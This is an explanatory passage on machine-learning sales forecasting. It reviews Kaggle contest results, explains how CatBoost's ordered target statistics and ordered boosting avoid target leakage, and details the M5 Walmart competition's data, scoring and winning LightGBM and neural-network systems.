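Bojer and Meldgaard conclude from these results that machine learning beats statistical methods on series that are disaggregated (for example, one per product and shop), intermittent (with many zeros), and accompanied by relevant outside information, either a hierarchy of products and shops or covariates such as promotions. Covariates helped when their future values were known in advance, as with promotions, holidays and reservations. Weather and economic figures helped little, even though the contests supplied their actual values.

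Of the three properties, the zeros explain the results least well. By the reviewers' count, more than 98% of the series in Stormy Weather had some zeros, and statistical methods won there. In Wikipedia the share was only about 26%, and machine learning won. More than 98% of Rossmann's series also had zeros, but mainly because drugstores sell nothing when they are closed. Entrants knew about these closures in advance, whereas nobody can foresee the next sale of a slow-selling product, and Jacobusse left the closed days out of training. Disaggregation explains the results only a little better, since Rossmann's series were totals for whole shops.

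The availability of useful covariates best distinguishes the contests that trees won from those they didn't. Rossmann, Favorita and Recruit had useful covariates, and trees won or shared the win in all three. The first Walmart contest, Stormy Weather and Wikipedia had almost none beyond the holidays, and trees did not come first in any of them. A plausible reason is that a tree can isolate promoted Fridays before a holiday with a few splits, while a classical model for a single series needs someone to specify that combination in advance. M4, held in 2018 on 100,000 series without covariates, fits the pattern. Its winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and its runner-up used boosted trees only to weight the forecasts of statistical methods.

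The timing of the contests may also explain which methods won, and six contests are too few to rule this out. Statistical methods won the two oldest contests. XGBoost didn't exist for the first and was new at the second, and nobody had yet worked out the rolling statistics and counters that Jacobusse later used. Bojer and Meldgaard acknowledge that it is impossible to say whether statistical methods would still win them today. Later entrants also copied freely from earlier winners, so the six results are not fully independent.

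The review also rests on incomplete information, because entrants do not have to publish their methods and many did not. In the 2020 version, Bojer and Meldgaard could classify about 60 of the 150 entries in the top 25 places, and only six of 25 at Rossmann. Top finishers were more likely to report their methods, so the winners' methods are fairly certain, but a claim such as "the best entry with trees alone came seventeenth" holds only for entries with a description. The reviewers consider it unlikely that users of one method were more willing to share than others. They also had no access to the true values for the test periods, so they could not test whether differences were statistically significant or try another error measure. All six contests asked for a single number for each day or week, so the results do not show how well the methods estimate uncertainty.

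### Nine predictions for M5

Before the results of M5 were known, Bojer and Meldgaard published nine hypotheses about the contest, whose data resembled Favorita's. Most of them held.

They expected the winner to train on many series at once, and the winning entry did average LightGBM models that each learned from a whole group of series. They also expected the top teams to rely heavily on hold-out periods, and prices, promotions and events to improve accuracy. The leading teams used both hold-out periods and these variables, although a ranking alone cannot show how much the variables helped. They also predicted that entrants in the parallel contest on uncertainty would adapt trees and networks by training them on a quantile loss, which lets a model estimate, for example, the value that sales will stay below 90% of the time. The winner did so with LightGBM.

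Another hypothesis was that trees and neural networks would both do well and beat the established benchmarks. The top entries supported this, with trees first and an entry using only neural networks third, but most teams did not beat the benchmarks. According to the organisers' report, *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best one, which was ordinary exponential smoothing applied to each product in each shop and then added up. The percentage is somewhat unfair, because 2,939 teams stopped submitting before the final phase. But even if all 415 came from the remaining 2,568, about five in six of those did worse than exponential smoothing. If most teams were familiar with machine learning, as the organisers assume, that familiarity was not enough to beat the benchmark.

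Many teams also made a better forecast than the one they chose. The organisers calculate that 672 teams made at least one submission that would have beaten the benchmark, and they attribute the poor choices to misleading validation scores. This is stronger evidence for hold-out testing than the winners' habits, because it includes teams that did not choose their best forecast.

Ensembles took the top places in the M5, as Bojer and Meldgaard had predicted, but they had expected those ensembles to combine trees and neural networks, as at Favorita and Recruit. The winner used only trees, and the third-placed entry used only neural networks. The runner-up combined the two by adjusting LightGBM forecasts for single products until their totals agreed with a neural network's forecasts for larger groups. Bojer and Meldgaard had also hoped for new strategies for hierarchical data, and the runner-up's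 method comes closest to one. The winner forecast individual products and added them up.

The remaining two predictions are harder to judge. The reviewers expected M5's series to resemble Favorita's, with less trend and more randomness than in earlier M competitions. The many zeros in M5 fit this, but a proper check would repeat their measurements on the M5 data. They also thought that information on products and shops would widen the gap between global and local models compared with M4. The five prize-winners in M5 were more than 20% better than the best benchmark, which was a local method, and no other team managed that. However, this gap also includes the effects of covariates, ensembles and months of tuning. Isolating the effect of shared training would require training the same model both globally and locally.

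## CatBoost and the order of the data

The boosted-tree wins described so far came from XGBoost and LightGBM. The third widely used library, CatBoost, comes from the Russian internet company Yandex. Its name is short for "categorical boosting", and *CatBoost* (Dorogush, Ershov and Gulin, 2018) presents it as a library that handles categorical features, meaning columns such as shop, product or weekday whose values are labels. Its training method relies on putting the rows in an order, which by default is random and unrelated to their dates.

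### Averages that contain their own answer

A tree splits a column at a threshold, which means little when the column holds labels. One remedy is to give each category its own 0/1 column, which works for seven weekdays but is impractical for thousands of products. Another is to replace each category with a single number, usually called a target statistic, which is the average target of the category's rows. A shop's name, for example, becomes the shop's average sales. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, consider this the most efficient way to use a category, but they show that the obvious way of computing the average leaks the target into the feature.

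The obvious way takes the average over all training rows in the category and blends it with a prior $p$, often the mean of the whole data set, so that a category with few rows does not get an extreme value. The constant $a$ sets the weight of the prior:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{(\text{sum of all targets in the category}) + a\,p}{(\text{number of rows in the category}) + a}.$$

Suppose one store has three rows with sales of 4, 6 and 8, and let $p = 5$ and $a = 1$. Each row gets (18 + 5)/(3 + 1) = 5.75, a figure that includes the row's own sales. In a store with thousands of rows, a row's own sales barely change the figure. But a product that occurs only once in the table, with sales of y, gets (y + 5)/2, so sales of 1 become 3 and sales of 9 become 7. A tree can then work out the product's sales from the column alone. For a new product at forecast time, the column holds the prior, 5, so the rule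 the tree learned is useless. Prokhorenkova and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every category occurs once and the outcome is a coin toss. One cut classifies all the training rows correctly, but accuracy on new rows is 50%.

Leaving each row's own target out of its average still leaks the target. In the example, the three rows get 6.33, 5.67 and 5. These values fall as sales rise, so a tree can recover the sales exactly from them. Computing the averages on some rows and training on the others removes the leak, but leaves less data for both.

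CatBoost instead puts the rows in an order and computes each row's statistic from the rows before it:

$$\hat{x}_k = \frac{(\text{sum of earlier targets in the same category}) + a\,p}{(\text{number of earlier rows in the same category}) + a}.$$

The store's first row has no earlier rows, so it gets the prior, 5. The second gets (4 + 5)/(1 + 1) = 4.5, and the third gets (4 + 6 + 5)/(2 + 1) = 5. At forecast time, CatBoost uses all the training rows, so every method gives the same value.

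| Sales | Average over all rows | Leaving out the row itself | Earlier rows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.75 | 6.33 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 5.75 | 5 | 5 |
| New day | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

This is called the ordered target statistic. It never uses a row's own target to calculate that row's value, and every row remains available for training. Values for rows early in the order are noisy because they have few earlier rows to average. The values also depend on the order. If the rows came as 8, 4, 6, the row with sales of 4 would get 6.5 instead of 5. CatBoost therefore prepares several random orders and picks one for each tree. In the developers' tests, using nine orders instead of one lowered the log loss, a score for predicted probabilities, by 0.38% on average.

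The choice of statistic mattered much more. On eight data sets with categories, Prokhorenkova and colleagues replaced the ordered statistic with each of the others in turn and left the rest of CatBoost unchanged. The average over all rows raised the log loss by between 1.1% and 57%, and leaving out the row itself raised it by between 1.6% and 27%. Setting rows aside raised it least, by roughly 1% to 8%.

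CatBoost also combines categories while it grows a tree. After a cut on the shop column, it can form a new category for each pair of shop and weekday and compute an ordered statistic for it, in effect a shop's average sales on Mondays, for example. Allowing pairs lowered the log loss by 1.86% on average and by 11.3% at most. For Rossmann, Jacobusse built similar columns by hand, taking a shop's median sales on earlier Mondays with promotions. He used only recent periods, while CatBoost averages over everything earlier in its order.

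### Prediction shift and ordered boosting

Prokhorenkova and colleagues argue that ordinary boosting has a similar leak even without categorical features. With squared error, each new tree is fitted to the current model's residuals. That model was fitted to the same rows, so its residuals on them are smaller than its errors on new rows would be.

For example, if the three rows for the store with sales of 4, 6 and 8 share a leaf and the learning rate is 1, all three predictions are 6 and the residuals are −2, 0 and 2. If each prediction instead came from the other two rows, the predictions would be 7, 6 and 5 and the residuals −3, 0 and 3. The second set fairly represents the errors the model would make on a day it has not seen, but the next tree is fitted to the first set, which is a third too small. Prokhorenkova and colleagues use the term "prediction shift" for the difference between predictions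 on training rows and on new rows.

Their theorem gives its exact size in a simple case. The target is $y = c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$ without noise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model consists of two trees with one cut each, the first on $x_1$ and the second on $x_2$, and the learning rate is 1. If each tree gets its own fresh sample of $n$ rows, the model is correct on average. If both trees use the same $n$ rows, the average prediction is

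$$c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 - \frac{1}{n-1}\,c_2\left(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

apart from a term that shrinks like $1/2^n$. The bias comes from the first tree. A training row with $x_2 = 1$ raises the average of its own leaf, so its residual is too small, and the second tree underestimates the effect of $x_2$. Suppose $x_2$ marks a promotion that adds 10 units to sales. With 11 rows the model estimates the effect at about 9 units on average, with 101 rows at 9.9 and with 1,001 rows at 9.99.

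Ordered boosting uses the same remedy as the ordered statistic. In its pure form, it keeps a separate model for each position in the order, trained only on the rows up to that position, and computes each row's residual with the model trained on the rows before it. This would multiply the computation by the number of rows, so CatBoost keeps only the models for the first 2, 4, 8, 16 rows and so on. The residual of the thousandth row, for example, comes from a model trained on the first 512. These models share the same tree structure but have different leaf values. Once CatBoost has chosen the cuts, it computes the final model's leaf values from all rows in the ordinary way, so ordered boosting affects only which cuts the trees make. Training each tree on a random sample of the rows, a common option in boosting software, reduces prediction shift but does not remove it.

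CatBoost also builds unusual, symmetric trees, in which every node at the same depth makes the same split. A tree of depth 6, the default, therefore tests six conditions and has 64 leaves. If the first split separates December from the other months, the second must be the same for both groups, whereas LightGBM's leaf-by-leaf trees can split each group differently. Symmetric trees are less flexible, but they predict faster and are less likely to overfit. Users can also choose level-by-level or leaf-by-leaf growth, according to CatBoost's *Common parameters* page.

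### What ordered boosting gained

Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared ordered and plain boosting on nine classification tasks. The table lists the tasks by size, and a positive figure means plain boosting did worse.

| Data set | Rows | Change in log loss with plain boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Internet use | 10,108 | +3.9% |
| Amazon staff access | 32,769 | −0.6% |
| Census income | 48,842 | +1.1% |
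| Customer appetency | 50,000 | +0.5% |
| Customer churn | 50,000 | −0.06% |
| Upselling | 50,000 | +0.1% |
| Used-car purchases | 72,983 | −0.2% |
| Ad clicks | 399,482 | −0.05% |
| Epsilon (a 2008 contest) | 400,000 | +0.6% |

Ordered boosting did better than plain boosting on five data sets and slightly worse on four. The developers note that the two largest gains came on small data sets, as the theorem would suggest, but plain boosting did better on the second-smallest set. Their other experiment is better evidence on the effect of size. They trained both modes on random fractions of each data set, and plain boosting fell further behind as the fraction shrank. Ordered mode took about 1.7 times as long per tree as plain mode.

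A global forecasting model is usually trained on far more rows than most of these data sets contain. The Rossmann table had about a million, and a bias of the order of $1/(n-1)$ is negligible at that size, although it may be larger in leaves that hold few rows. Ordered boosting should therefore help forecasting most when a local model is fitted to one series, or when a new business has little history.

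CatBoost had a lower log loss than LightGBM and XGBoost on all nine tasks. LightGBM's was 0.1% to 17% higher and XGBoost's 0.04% to 17% higher. The developers had given the other two libraries columns with ordered statistics, so those alone cannot explain the gap. When they switched off CatBoost's special features and gave all three libraries the same columns, the average difference in log loss was 0.2%, in favour of the other two, and CatBoost's 17% lead on the Amazon data disappeared. Plain boosting had done slightly better than ordered boosting on that data, so the lead must have come mainly from combining categories and from recomputing the statistics in several orders. All nine tasks are yes-or-no classification, not forecasting, and the theory assumes that rows are independent, which successive days of sales are not.

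### Random order and calendar order

The developers describe the random order as an artificial "time". Each row's history is the rows before it in this order, but those rows may have later dates. If a store has rows for 1, 2 and 3 June, the statistic for 1 June may well include the sales of 2 and 3 June. This makes no difference for independent rows, since any order is equally valid for them.

The `has_time` option replaces the random order with the order of the rows in the input, or with the order of a timestamp column if there is one. According to the documentation, it turns off random reordering both when CatBoost converts categories to numbers and when it chooses the structure of a tree. The option is off by default, so a forecaster who passes CatBoost a table with dates and keeps the default settings gets a random order.

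A separate setting, `boosting_type`, controls whether CatBoost uses ordered boosting, and its default depends on the hardware. On a CPU the default is plain boosting, whatever the size of the data. On a GPU the default is ordered boosting up to 50,000 rows and plain boosting above that, but always plain for problems with more than two classes. CatBoost's *Speeding up the training* page gives ordered boosting as the default for small data sets without mentioning the hardware, which is misleading for anyone training on a CPU. CatBoost uses ordered statistics for categories in both modes.

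These defaults limit what `has_time` can do. In plain mode, row order affects only the target statistics, so a table with only numerical columns should give much the same model with the option on or off. Yohou's *How to Forecast with CatBoost*, a guide to a forecasting library, trains CatBoost on electricity demand 1, 3, 6 and 12 steps earlier and leaves `has_time` off, which is harmless on a CPU. The option matters once the table contains shop, product or weekday as categories. By default, CatBoost usually encodes a category with only two values as a 0/1 column, and it uses target statistics for the rest.

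A forecaster who turns the option on also has to check how the table is sorted. Many tables list one shop's whole history before the next shop's. The average for each shop is then correct, but the average for Mondays isn't, because a January row for shop 2 follows all of shop 1's rows up to December, so its average includes data from later dates. Sorting by date solves this, as does giving every row a date with the Python package's `set_timestamp` function.

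### What calendar order prevents

All training rows lie before the forecast date, so a random order never reveals the real future, but it makes the column behave differently in training than in use. In the earlier example of a trend, a shop's monthly sales rose from 10 to 60 in steps of 10. Ignoring the prior, the average of all earlier months in calendar order is 10 in month 2, 15 in month 3 and 30 in month 6. Sales are always exactly twice this average, including in month 7, when the average is 35 and sales are 70. In a random order, the column averages 40 for month 1 and 30 for month 6, leaving out orders in which the month comes first. The column is then highest when sales are lowest, which will mislead the model in month 7.

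However, when CatBoost uses only calendar order, it can't even out the noise by switching between orders, so the earliest rows always have the noisiest statistics. On a series without a trend or other lasting change, a random order may well do better.

Calendar order also leaves a mismatch between training and forecasting several weeks ahead. In training, a row's statistic includes sales up to the previous day, but in a 28-day forecast, the statistic for the last day is four weeks old. The difference is slight for a shop with years of history but can be large for a product launched last month.

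The option has no effect on several other problems that come up in forecasting:

- Lags and rolling statistics reach CatBoost as finished columns, so any target leakage in them is there before training starts.
- Validation is up to the user. In its R package, CatBoost shuffles the rows by default before cross-validation.
- The statistic weights a sale from three years ago the same as one from last week, so it adjusts slowly when a shop's sales shift to a new level.
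- CatBoost cannot extend a trend any more than the other libraries can, even with the column in the right order, so Wideł's advice to train on changes still applies.

LightGBM and XGBoost users get the same protection by computing the averages themselves. They sort the table by date, take each shop's cumulative mean up to the day before the row, and blend in a prior for short histories. They can also stop the average 28 days before the row, which `has_time` cannot do, to remove the mismatch for longer horizons. Most forecasters already use a form of this, since a rolling mean of a shop's past sales is a target statistic that uses only recent rows. Passing the shop to LightGBM as a category does not give the same protection, because LightGBM then groups shops by their gradients, summed over all the training rows in a node regardless of date.

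CatBoost's ordered statistics should help a forecaster most when the table has many categories, few hand-made averages and products with short histories. No published study seems to have tested this by comparing forecasts with `has_time` on and off. Such a test would take little work. It would run the same model on the same columns under both settings for several forecast dates, using one data set with strong trends and another without.

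### Comparisons on forecasting tasks

CatBoost has a strong record on ordinary tables. Valeriy Manokhin, who sells a book about the library, collects the benchmarks in *Where CatBoost beats XGBoost and LightGBM*. In one covering 111 data sets, CatBoost was the best method on 19, LightGBM on 15 and XGBoost on 5. In another, with 176 data sets and 19 methods, CatBoost's average rank was 5.06, against 6.38 for XGBoost and 7.80 for LightGBM. Manokhin still concludes that no single library is best everywhere. These benchmarks do not cover forecasting. A CatBoost entry won the VN2 inventory contest, but that does not show how LightGBM would have done with the same columns.

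CatBoost did badly in the largest direct comparison on sales data. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, trained ten global models on the M5 data and on VN1, a 2024 contest on the weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. He was studying how often a model needs retraining, but his results also allow a comparison of the libraries. He forecast 28 days ahead for M5 and 13 weeks ahead for VN1, and repeated the forecasts over a full year of test data. The error measure divides a model's error by that of a naive forecast on the training data, and lower is better.

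| Model | Error on M5 | Error on VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 1.898 |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 3.540 |
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 7.564 |
| CatBoost | 0.931 | 6.384 |

These figures are for weekly retraining. On M5, CatBoost did worse than linear regression and was the only model whose accuracy varied noticeably when Zanotti changed the retraining schedule. The gap was smaller for forecasts of uncertainty, where CatBoost scored 0.282, against 0.245 for XGBoost and 0.247 for LightGBM.

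The comparison is weaker evidence about the libraries than it seems, because Zanotti took the most important settings from top contest solutions and otherwise kept the defaults. The M5 winner had used LightGBM, so good settings for LightGBM were public. They do not carry over to CatBoost, whose symmetric trees do not use the leaf count or the minimum number of rows per leaf. On VN1, no model had an error below 1.4, and Zanotti mentions the lack of published settings as a possible reason. LightGBM's error there was almost twice XGBoost's, although the two use nearly the same algorithm, which also suggests that the settings were responsible. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025), which leaves out CatBoost, found equally erratic gaps between XGBoost and LightGBM. Their errors were 4.833 and 4.847 in one test setup, and 6.027 and 10.758 in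 another.

All of Zanotti's tree models also received lags, rolling averages and expanding averages, which are means over a series' whole past. These features served the same purpose as CatBoost's ordered statistics, which therefore had little to add.

Other comparisons are closer. *EnsembleCI* (2025) compares forecasts of carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity on a power grid. On ten grids, LightGBM's average percentage error was 17.57% lower than that of an earlier specialised model, and CatBoost's was 16.49% lower. XGBoost did worse than both. The gap of about one percentage point between LightGBM and CatBoost is too small to show which is better.

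Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast the next day's return for US stocks from 2001 to 2023, retraining every year on past data only. They then simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and betting against the tenth with the lowest. Among the conventional models, CatBoost had the best ratio of return to risk when the inputs covered the past 21, 252 or 512 trading days, with XGBoost and LightGBM close behind. With 512 days of inputs, CatBoost predicted the direction of the next return correctly only 51.16% of the time, and its squared error was 0.03% higher than that of always forecasting zero. The simulated profits are before trading costs, which reduce them sharply.

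Neither kind of ordering explains much of that result. The only inputs were past returns, so there were no categories to convert. The training data grew to about 131 million daily returns, and the conventional models ran mainly on CPUs, so at its default settings CatBoost would have used plain boosting. The remaining possible explanations are the symmetric trees and the other defaults. Rigid trees may help when the data are almost entirely noise, but Rahimikia and colleagues did not test this.

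## The M5 competition of 2020

M5 ran on Kaggle from 3 March to 30 June 2020. Teams forecast four weeks of Walmart's daily sales, and entries built on LightGBM took four of the top five places. Earlier M competitions had used mostly unrelated series without covariates, whereas M5's series covered related products, included many days with no sales, and came with prices and a calendar of events.

### Data and rules

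Walmart supplied the unit sales of 3,049 products in ten shops, four in California and three each in Texas and Wisconsin. This gave 30,490 series, one for each product in each shop. The products fell into three categories (foods, household goods and hobbies) and seven departments. The record covered 1,969 days, from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016, although many products came on sale partway through. According to de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, 73% of the series were intermittent and another 17% were "lumpy", meaning that sales were both infrequent and very uneven in size.

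Entrants also received covariates: each product's average weekly price in each shop; the dates of holidays and of sporting, cultural and religious events; and the days on which shops in each state accepted payments from SNAP, the federal food-aid programme.

The organisers first released 1,913 days of sales. The next 28 days served as a hidden validation set, and Kaggle's public leaderboard showed each team its error on them. On 1 June 2020 the organisers published those sales, and teams then forecast the last 28 days, 23 May to 19 June 2016, without feedback. Each team could enter only one set of forecasts for the final ranking. If a team did not choose one, Kaggle took the set with the best validation score.

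Teams submitted forecasts for the 30,490 product-shop series only. The organisers added these up in 11 further ways, for example by department, by shop or for Walmart as a whole, which brought the total to 42,840 series on 12 levels. The forecasts for a state's shops therefore added up to the forecast for the state.

The competition had 7,092 participants in 5,507 teams, who submitted 88,136 sets of forecasts. The organisers ran 24 benchmarks: 16 statistical methods, four machine-learning methods and four averages of other benchmarks.

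### How the score works

The error measure for a single series is the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE. It divides the squared error of the forecasts by the squared error that a naive forecast, which repeats the previous day's sales, would have made on the training data:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{B}}, \qquad A = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \cdots + e_h^2}{h}, \qquad B = \frac{d_2^2 + d_3^2 + \cdots + d_n^2}{n-1}.$$

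Here $e_j$ is the forecast error on day $j$ of the forecast horizon, which was $h = 28$ days in M5, $n$ is the number of past days, and $d_t$ is the change in sales from past day $t-1$ to past day $t$. Suppose a product sold 0, 2, 1 and 3 units on four days, the forecast for the next two days is 2 and 2, and actual sales are 1 and 4. The forecast errors are 1 and 2, and their mean square is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Past sales changed from day to day by 2, 1 and 2 units, with a mean square of (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. The RMSSE is √(2.5/3), or about 0.91, so the forecast is slightly more accurate than the naive forecast was on past sales.

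M5 also calculated the denominator only from a product's first day with a sale, so that the months before it reached the shelf did not affect its score. If the four days are the product's whole history, the opening 0 drops out, the remaining changes are 1 and 2, and the RMSSE becomes √(2.5/2.5) = 1.

Makridakis and colleagues chose squared errors because many of the daily sales figures were zero. If a product sells one unit on four days out of ten and nothing on the others, a constant forecast of 0 has the lowest absolute error, but a shop that ordered stock based on it would have empty shelves. The constant forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.4, the average.

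The overall score, the weighted RMSSE or WRMSSE, is a weighted sum over all 42,840 series. Each series is weighted by its share of dollar sales in the last 28 days of training data. Each of the 12 levels contains all the Walmart sales in the data, grouped differently, so each level gets one twelfth of the total weight. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-shop series together. The nine levels above the individual products contain 154 series and have three quarters of the total weight.

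### Results

The winning entry had a WRMSSE of 0.520, which was 22.4% lower than the 0.671 of the best benchmark, an exponential smoothing method that most teams failed to beat. The organisers used a program to choose the type of smoothing for each series and gave the method no covariates.

The other four prize-winners scored 0.528, 0.536, 0.536 and 0.536, and the team in fiftieth place scored 0.576, 14% better than the benchmark. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat the benchmark at all, 249 of them by more than 5%. About 36% of teams beat a forecast that repeats the previous week (0.847), and not quite half beat one that repeats the last day (1.752). Many of the teams in these counts had stopped submitting before the final phase.

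The organisers' machine-learning benchmarks were a neural network and a random forest, each trained in a local version (one model per series) and a global version (one model for all the series). All four scored between 0.96 and 1.07, which is worse than repeating the previous week's sales. Their inputs were the last 14 days of sales and, in the global versions, two measures of how often and how evenly the product sold. Training a flexible model across all the series was therefore not enough to do well. None of the 24 benchmarks used boosted trees, so the official results include no plain LightGBM model to compare with the elaborate ones.

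### The five winning systems

YeonJun In, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won the competition. (The organisers' 2020 report gives his surname as Im, but he publishes as In.) He trained one LightGBM model for each of the 10 shops, each of the 30 shop-category combinations and each of the 70 shop-department combinations. He built each of these 110 models in a direct and a recursive version, for a total of 220. His forecast for each product in each shop is the unweighted average of six forecasts, from both versions of the relevant shop, shop-category and shop-department models.

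In and Jung (2022), in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*, describe partial pooling as a compromise between one model for all series and one model per series. A smaller pool has fewer rows, but it lets the trees adapt to the sales patterns of a particular department. Over the last four 28-day windows, which In used for testing, the recursive models were more accurate on average than the direct ones, but their errors varied more from window to window, so he kept both.

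Matthias Anderer, the runner-up, trained one LightGBM model per shop on calendar and price columns, without any past sales. Those columns give little indication of whether sales are currently rising or falling, so he estimated the trend with N-BEATS, a neural network that forecasts a series from its own past alone. He applied N-BEATS to the five most aggregated levels (total, states, shops, categories and departments) and scaled the LightGBM forecasts to match. His final forecast was the average of five versions, each with a different estimate of the trend. This method resembles the detrending described earlier, with N-BEATS in place of the fitted line.

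Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third without using trees. They averaged the forecasts of 43 snapshots of 12 recurrent neural networks, saved at the points in training where the networks did best on 14 past four-week windows. The networks were based on DeepAR, an Amazon design that predicts a probability distribution for each coming day. They forecast recursively, and Jeon and Seong trained them on samples of their own predictions instead of true past sales, much as Suilin had done in the Wikipedia contest. The networks had about 100 input columns, similar to In's.

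Masanori Miyahara came fourth with the simplest of the systems. He trained one LightGBM model for each shop and each of the four weeks ahead, 40 in all, and used only direct forecasting. He did not tune the training settings. In's error was only about 3% lower, even with 180 more models, recursive versions and the other differences between the two entries.

Alan Lahoud, in fifth place, used only seven LightGBM models, one per department, and forecast recursively. He then rescaled the results so that average sales for each department in each shop equalled those of the previous 28 days. This assumes that average sales stay the same, which is often reasonable over four weeks. He was the only one of the five to validate on a random sample of days instead of recent windows. Random sampling usually makes forecasts look more accurate than they are.

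To check the prize-winners' results, the organisers reran their code, and all the scores came within 2% of the originals.

### Where the gains lay

The table gives the WRMSSE on each level for the exponential-smoothing benchmark and the top three entries.

| Sales added up by | Series | Benchmark | In | Anderer | Jeon and Seong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.236 |
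| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.319 |
| Shop | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.421 |
| Category | 3 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.308 |
| Department | 7 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.397 |
| State and category | 9 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 0.381 | 0.405 |
| State and department | 21 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.496 |
| Shop and category | 30 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Shop and department | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
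| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.950 |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.917 |
| Product and shop | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.875 |
| Average of the levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.536 |

In's error was 53% lower than the benchmark's for total sales but only 3% lower for individual products in individual shops. Similarly, the top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by an average of about 40% for total sales and about 3% on the three product levels. About 94% of In's advantage over the benchmark came from the 154 aggregated series.

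Forecasts can be hardly better than the benchmark's for single products and yet far better for total sales, because random errors tend to cancel when they are added up and shared errors do not. Suppose the forecasts for 100 products each have a random error of 1 unit, unrelated between products, and a further error of 0.3 units that they all share because the model misjudges Saturdays. The typical error for one product is √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04. In the total, the random errors amount to 10 units and the shared errors to 30, so the typical error is √(100 + 900) = 31.6. If a better model halves the shared error, the typical error falls by 3% for one product, to 1.01, and by 43% for the total, to 18.0. The gains in M5 look much like this. The leading teams predicted the movements that affect many products at once more accurately, but they could do little about the randomness of a single product's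 sales.

The ranking changes a good deal if every series counts equally. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams and the benchmark on each of the 42,840 series and averaged the ranks. The winner, In, came 13th, Jeon and Seong came sixth, Miyahara 17th and Lahoud 29th. Anderer, the runner-up, came 47th of the 50 teams. The exponential-smoothing benchmark finished ahead of Anderer and eight other teams in the top 50. SHJ, eighth overall, had the best average rank. In M4, by contrast, the five most accurate methods were also the top five by average rank. The M5 winners had concentrated on what the score rewarded, which was accuracy on the totals and on the expensive, fast-selling products.

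The last row before the average matters most to someone who orders stock for one shop. In that row, the best entry, wyzJack (sixth overall), scored 0.875, about 4% better than exponential smoothing. Errors on the product levels grew as the forecast reached further ahead, while errors on the higher levels stayed about the same over the 28 days.

The final order among the leaders depends on a single four-week period. The nine upper levels are different sums of the same sales, so an entry that happened to get overall sales in June 2016 right gained on all nine at once. Scores for total sales within the top 50 ranged from 0.162 to 0.359, and the team in 28th place had the best one. A different month could well have reordered the top ten, but it's much less likely to have erased a 20% lead over the benchmark.

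### How many of the top 50 used LightGBM

The M5 organisers had descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 teams' methods, collected by email and from posts on Kaggle, though accounts of the competition often state that nearly all 50 used LightGBM. They describe only one of the 17, the third-placed entry, as not using boosted trees. Most of the rest resembled In's, with direct and recursive LightGBM models trained per shop or department. A few combined LightGBM with a Kalman filter for some series (16th), a pooled linear regression (17th) or neural networks (21st).

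Nothing comparable is known about the other 33 teams. Most of them probably used LightGBM too, since the discussions and shared code on Kaggle centred on it, but the organisers' conclusion that all 50 top methods were machine learning goes beyond their evidence. The 50 entries were also not all independent. Those in 22nd and 23rd place have identical scores, to three decimals, on all 12 levels, so their forecasts must have been the same or nearly the same. Around 650 notebooks of public code were available, so other teams probably also shared large parts of their models.

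### The contest on uncertainty

In a parallel contest on the same data, 909 teams forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The M5 uncertainty competition* that each team had to predict nine quantiles per series: the median and the lower and upper limits of the intervals that should contain sales 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% of the time. Teams had to forecast all 42,840 series, nearly 10.8 million numbers in total, because quantiles do not add up as averages do. If ten products each stay below five units on 99% of days, their total will stay below 50 on far more than 99% of days, unless they all sell well on the same days.

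The score used the quantile loss mentioned earlier, also called the pinball loss, which penalises forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates. At the 0.975 quantile, which sales should exceed only 2.5% of the time, the loss is 0.975 for each unit that sales rise above the forecast and 0.025 for each unit that they fall below it. A forecast of 10 thus has a loss of 3.9 if sales are 14 and 0.1 if they are 6. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss on days when sales are above it and adds a little on all the others, so the average loss is lowest when sales are below the forecast 97.5% of the time. The organisers divided each series' loss by its average day-to-day change and weighted the series by dollar sales, as in the accuracy contest.

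A. David Lainder and Russell Wolfinger, competing as Everyday Low SPLices, won with a score of 0.154, ahead of the runner-up, GoodsForecast, at 0.159. The winners used LightGBM. According to Lokad, a supply-chain software company whose own team came sixth, they used no price data and no data from outside the contest. Their forecasts took a couple of hours to run on a workstation.

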